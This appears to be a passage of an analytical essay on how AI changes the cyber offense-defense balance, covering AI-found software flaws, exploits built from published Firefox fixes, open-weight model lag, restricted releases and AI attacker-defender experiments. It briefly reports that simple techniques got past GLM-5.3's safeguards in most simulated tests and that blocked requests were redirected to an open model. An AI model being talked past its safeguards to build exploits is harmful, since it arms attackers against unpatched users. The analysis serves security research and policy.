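AI turned out to search more like people than like fuzzers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, reported that its model GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects. The backlog of unfixed reports in 2026 is close to what Lohn and Jackson feared.

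Exploit writing has also moved towards their "instant" case. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the Firefox browser, for which Mozilla publishes fixes before shipping them to users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from those fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

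Firefox is one of the most favourable cases for defenders, because Mozilla controls the whole path from fix to update. Even so, its users were exposed before an update was available to install. Lohn and Jackson treat having a patch before the exploit exists as a head start, but this does little good if the patch reveals the flaw.

An exploit is still only part of an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert points out that an attacker would also have to get Firefox users to visit the malicious page. Lohn and Jackson's model took its exploit data from collections of existing exploits, but nobody ever attacks the typical flaw, so the model probably overstates the danger of such a flaw. This bias should have less effect on the comparison between the model's rows.

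The median time to fully patch a known-exploited flaw rose in Verizon's latest review. Lohn and Jackson wrote in 2022 that patching times were shrinking, which so far has been too hopeful about how quickly patches get installed.

### How long a head start lasts

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. It argued that similar abilities would soon spread and that defenders should use the time before then to find and fix flaws.

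This argument depends on how long attackers wait for a model as good as the defenders' (L) and how long defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix (D). If D is shorter than L and only the newest models can find a flaw, defenders can remove it before attackers are able to find it. Defenders who iterate slowly could still succeed if L were long enough.

Open-weight models give a rough estimate of L, because attackers can use them without a provider's filters. The research group Epoch AI combines cybersecurity test results into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch therefore estimated that open models were six to seven months behind. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Some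 scores are based on only a few tests.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This is closer to Epoch's estimate than it looks, because the two measure the lag differently. UK AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model that performs similarly, while Epoch counts to the date of its estimate. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, the closed models with similar scores were only four or five months old. By Epoch's count, the gap then grew because no better open model appeared.

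The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo in early December. Those numbers may not apply to hacking, especially for Kimi, because Moonshot removed security material from its training.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived. In their simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Whether GLM-5.3 is comparable is open to some dispute, because Anthropic competes with its developer, Z.ai, and the model scores slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. Still,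 the head start was probably closer to five months than to a year.

Five months was too short to patch much open-source software. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in it were still unpatched in November. Partners who fixed their own code probably did better.

A head start also helps defenders only while a flaw stays secret. Mozilla's fixes revealed where the Firefox flaws were, so GLM-5.3 didn't need to match the best closed models at finding them. Each patch that a Glasswing partner publishes can help attackers with weaker models in the same way. Restricting access to stronger models delays attackers' search for unknown flaws but doesn't get patches installed any faster.

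### Who a restricted release leaves out

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had come too close to restricted ones for restrictions to matter much. Restrictions also exclude defenders. By June, Anthropic had invited about 200 organizations into Glasswing, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It has since opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

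Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a case that favours open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in and turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Z.ai says an open world needs "an open shield" and offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also admits it can't control what people do with the weights.

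Lambert had gone further, writing a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed. Black October, as some people called it, then brought a rush of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab. Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it.

His evidence was weak even before October. It covered just one quiet month, and attackers got GLM-5.3 only after defenders had spent months searching their software with Mythos Preview. We can't tell from that release what would have happened if both sides had received such a model in April.

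If open models stay about six months behind, defenders get a new head start with each generation of closed models.

### When more searching helps the defence

A real program contains a finite number of flaws, although the power law for human researchers sets no limit. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They used contest success functions, which are formulas that give the attacker's chance of winning based on each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

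A small example shows how this can happen in software. A program has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. An attacker can use only those that the attacker finds and the defenders miss, so

average number of usable flaws = 20p(1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
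|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

In every row, the two sides search equally well. The attacker usually finds nothing when both search badly, but nearly always finds something the defenders missed when both search moderately well. Defenders regain the advantage only when both search very thoroughly, and large programs require even more thorough searching. With 1,000 flaws instead of 20, a 99% search by both sides would leave the attacker about ten.

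If both sides run the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, as the duplicate reports to curl's maintainers suggest. This favours defenders, because attackers benefit only from flaws the defenders missed. Publishing fixes, however, favours attackers.

### New code and old machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive phase requires defenders to remove flaws faster than programmers add them. If AI doubled both rates, the program in the earlier example, which gained five flaws a month and lost a tenth of its existing ones, would still settle at 50 flaws.

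If programmers instead use AI to write ten times as much code, with as many flaws per line, and the share fixed only doubles, the total rises to 250. If checks before release also catch nine in ten of the new flaws, the total falls to 25. Good checks on new code could therefore move the software into the defensive phase, while faster repair alone may never do so. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for such checks.

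Old machines are harder to deal with. The table assumed that a fix protects everyone immediately, but in Qualys' data organizations had closed only about 91% of cases after a year. If each fix reaches 91% of machines, the average number of usable flaws on a machine is

20p(1 − 0.91p)

This peaks at about 5.5 and then falls, but even with perfect searching it never drops below 1.8, roughly its level when each side found only one flaw in ten. Beyond a certain point, better searching can't help these machines, because the defenders already know about the flaws and nobody has installed the fixes.

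Attackers may not need AI to find new flaws while so many old ones are still unpatched. In September, the security analyst Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no increase in zero-day use and thought years-old flaws were "keeping attackers well fed". This was his impression, not a measurement, and he asked readers to correct him. But it fits Verizon's finding that most of the flaws under persistent attack were at least two years old.

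### Programs that evolve against each other

Experiments can hold many of these conditions fixed. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs fight inside a simulated computer. The programs share a memory of about 8,000 cells and can overwrite each other's instructions, so a program can win by planting an instruction that stops its opponent. Some programs scatter these instructions throughout memory, some copy themselves, and some search for their opponent before attacking.

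Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and alter programs. A program scored higher the longer it survived and the fewer opponents survived with it. They kept the best program of each of many behavioural types, rather than only the best overall. When they stopped preserving variety in this way, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

First, they evolved a program against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96% of the human-written programs, at least one evolved program could beat or tie them. But a typical evolved program could beat or tie only 28% of them, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

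Next, they evolved programs over successive rounds. Each new program had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, starting from one of 96 human-written programs. The evolved programs gradually did better against 317 human-written programs they had not trained against. Programs from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed, though not in their code. This similarity in performance increased only weakly, and the trend was visible only across many runs.

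When each program faced only the previous winner, the experiment produced many cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The number of cycles fell by 77% when programs faced the winners of up to ten previous rounds. The same kind of adapting opponent can therefore produce a pattern closer to fluctuating selection or to an arms race, depending on how many past opponents it has to beat.

These results measure progress, not which side is ahead. The human programs are fixed opponents, like the standard panel of viruses in the HIV study. Earlier winners also never changed, so only the newest program could adapt. Core War also leaves out installation delays, such as the weeks hospitals can need to install a better program.

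### AI agents that attack and defend

Contests with separate attackers and defenders come closer to real security. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 fifteen-minute matches between two automated teams. Each team had one AI agent to protect its computer and another to break into the other team's identical one. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent received only the target's network address.

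| Result | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to do much better than attackers if patching one flaw counts as success, and the difference is statistically significant (P = 0.019). The advantage disappears if the service also has to stay up. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference under either of the stricter definitions of success, but with 46 teams they could easily have missed a moderate one. Patching one flaw and breaking into a machine are also different achievements, so equal percentages would not mean that the sides were evenly matched.

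In most matches neither team broke in, and only three were won by capturing the hidden target files. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similarly poor results from 20-minute matches between different models, which succeeded at only 20% to 40% of tasks and did worse at defending. Models have improved a great deal since, so the need to keep services running will probably stay relevant longer than these percentages.

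Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used larger simulated networks and gave attackers more time. They ran an AI attacker unopposed, then repeated the scenarios with AI defenders that strengthened machines and responded to intrusions during the attack. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against the defenders. In a simulated company, the defenders reduced the number of machines it compromised by 45% and slowed its progress to a third of the original speed.

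In the company scenario, detecting the attacker quickly wasn't enough to stop it. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of a system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect future improvements in AI to help both sides equally, which would keep such contests balanced. Their experiment compares networks with and without defenders, not successive generations of models, so it doesn't test this prediction. Their defenders could also change machines without having to ask permission, test an update for a week or wait for a supplier. The results show that automated defence can work very well when it has this freedom, but many real defenders don't have it.

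### Where the balance may settle

Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders". The strongest argument that this is possible combines Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive phase with developers' control over new software. Developers can search their code before anyone else sees it, using models at least as good as the attackers', and can fix flaws without revealing them through a public patch. If software companies do this consistently and old machines eventually go out of use, attackers should find fewer and fewer flaws to exploit. Progress would be measured by whether a newer model finds fewer serious flaws per release when it checks the same code, not by the number of patches.

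Lohn and Jackson's work supports a lasting advantage for attackers, although they don't call it permanent. If AI makes patches and exploits equally quick to write, attackers gain as long as installation stays slow. Hospitals and power stations have a reason to keep installing patches slowly however good AI becomes, because they are wary of faulty updates. The Firefox experiment strengthens the argument because it suggests that faster repair can give attackers more published clues. The argument would be weaker if tests made owners confident enough to install patches quickly, and Lohn and Jackson recommend developing such tests.

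Neither case has to hold for all software. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn later compiled nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and many could be true at once. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, recommends looking for especially vulnerable targets instead of trying to decide which side AI favours overall.

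The patching data support this approach. The table shows how many laptops and network devices are still exposed when an exploit arrives, if owners patch half of the remaining laptops every nine days and half of the remaining network devices every 232 days. The second figure is the median for the Cisco flaw in Qualys' study.

| | Laptops | Network equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit on day 32 | 9% | 91% |
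| Exploit on day 1 | 93% | 99.7% |
| Exploit on day 1, laptops patched ten times as fast | 46% | 99.7% |

Faster exploits affect the laptops far more, because most of the network equipment was exposed anyway. Automated patching would also help the laptops more. A web service that its owner can update within an hour would do better than either, if the owner learns of the flaw in time.

For the network equipment, automation may mainly increase the number of people who can attack it. A company with an old firewall may have been safe for years because nobody skilled enough thought attacking it was worth the trouble. An attacker with hundreds of AI agents can try with little extra effort.
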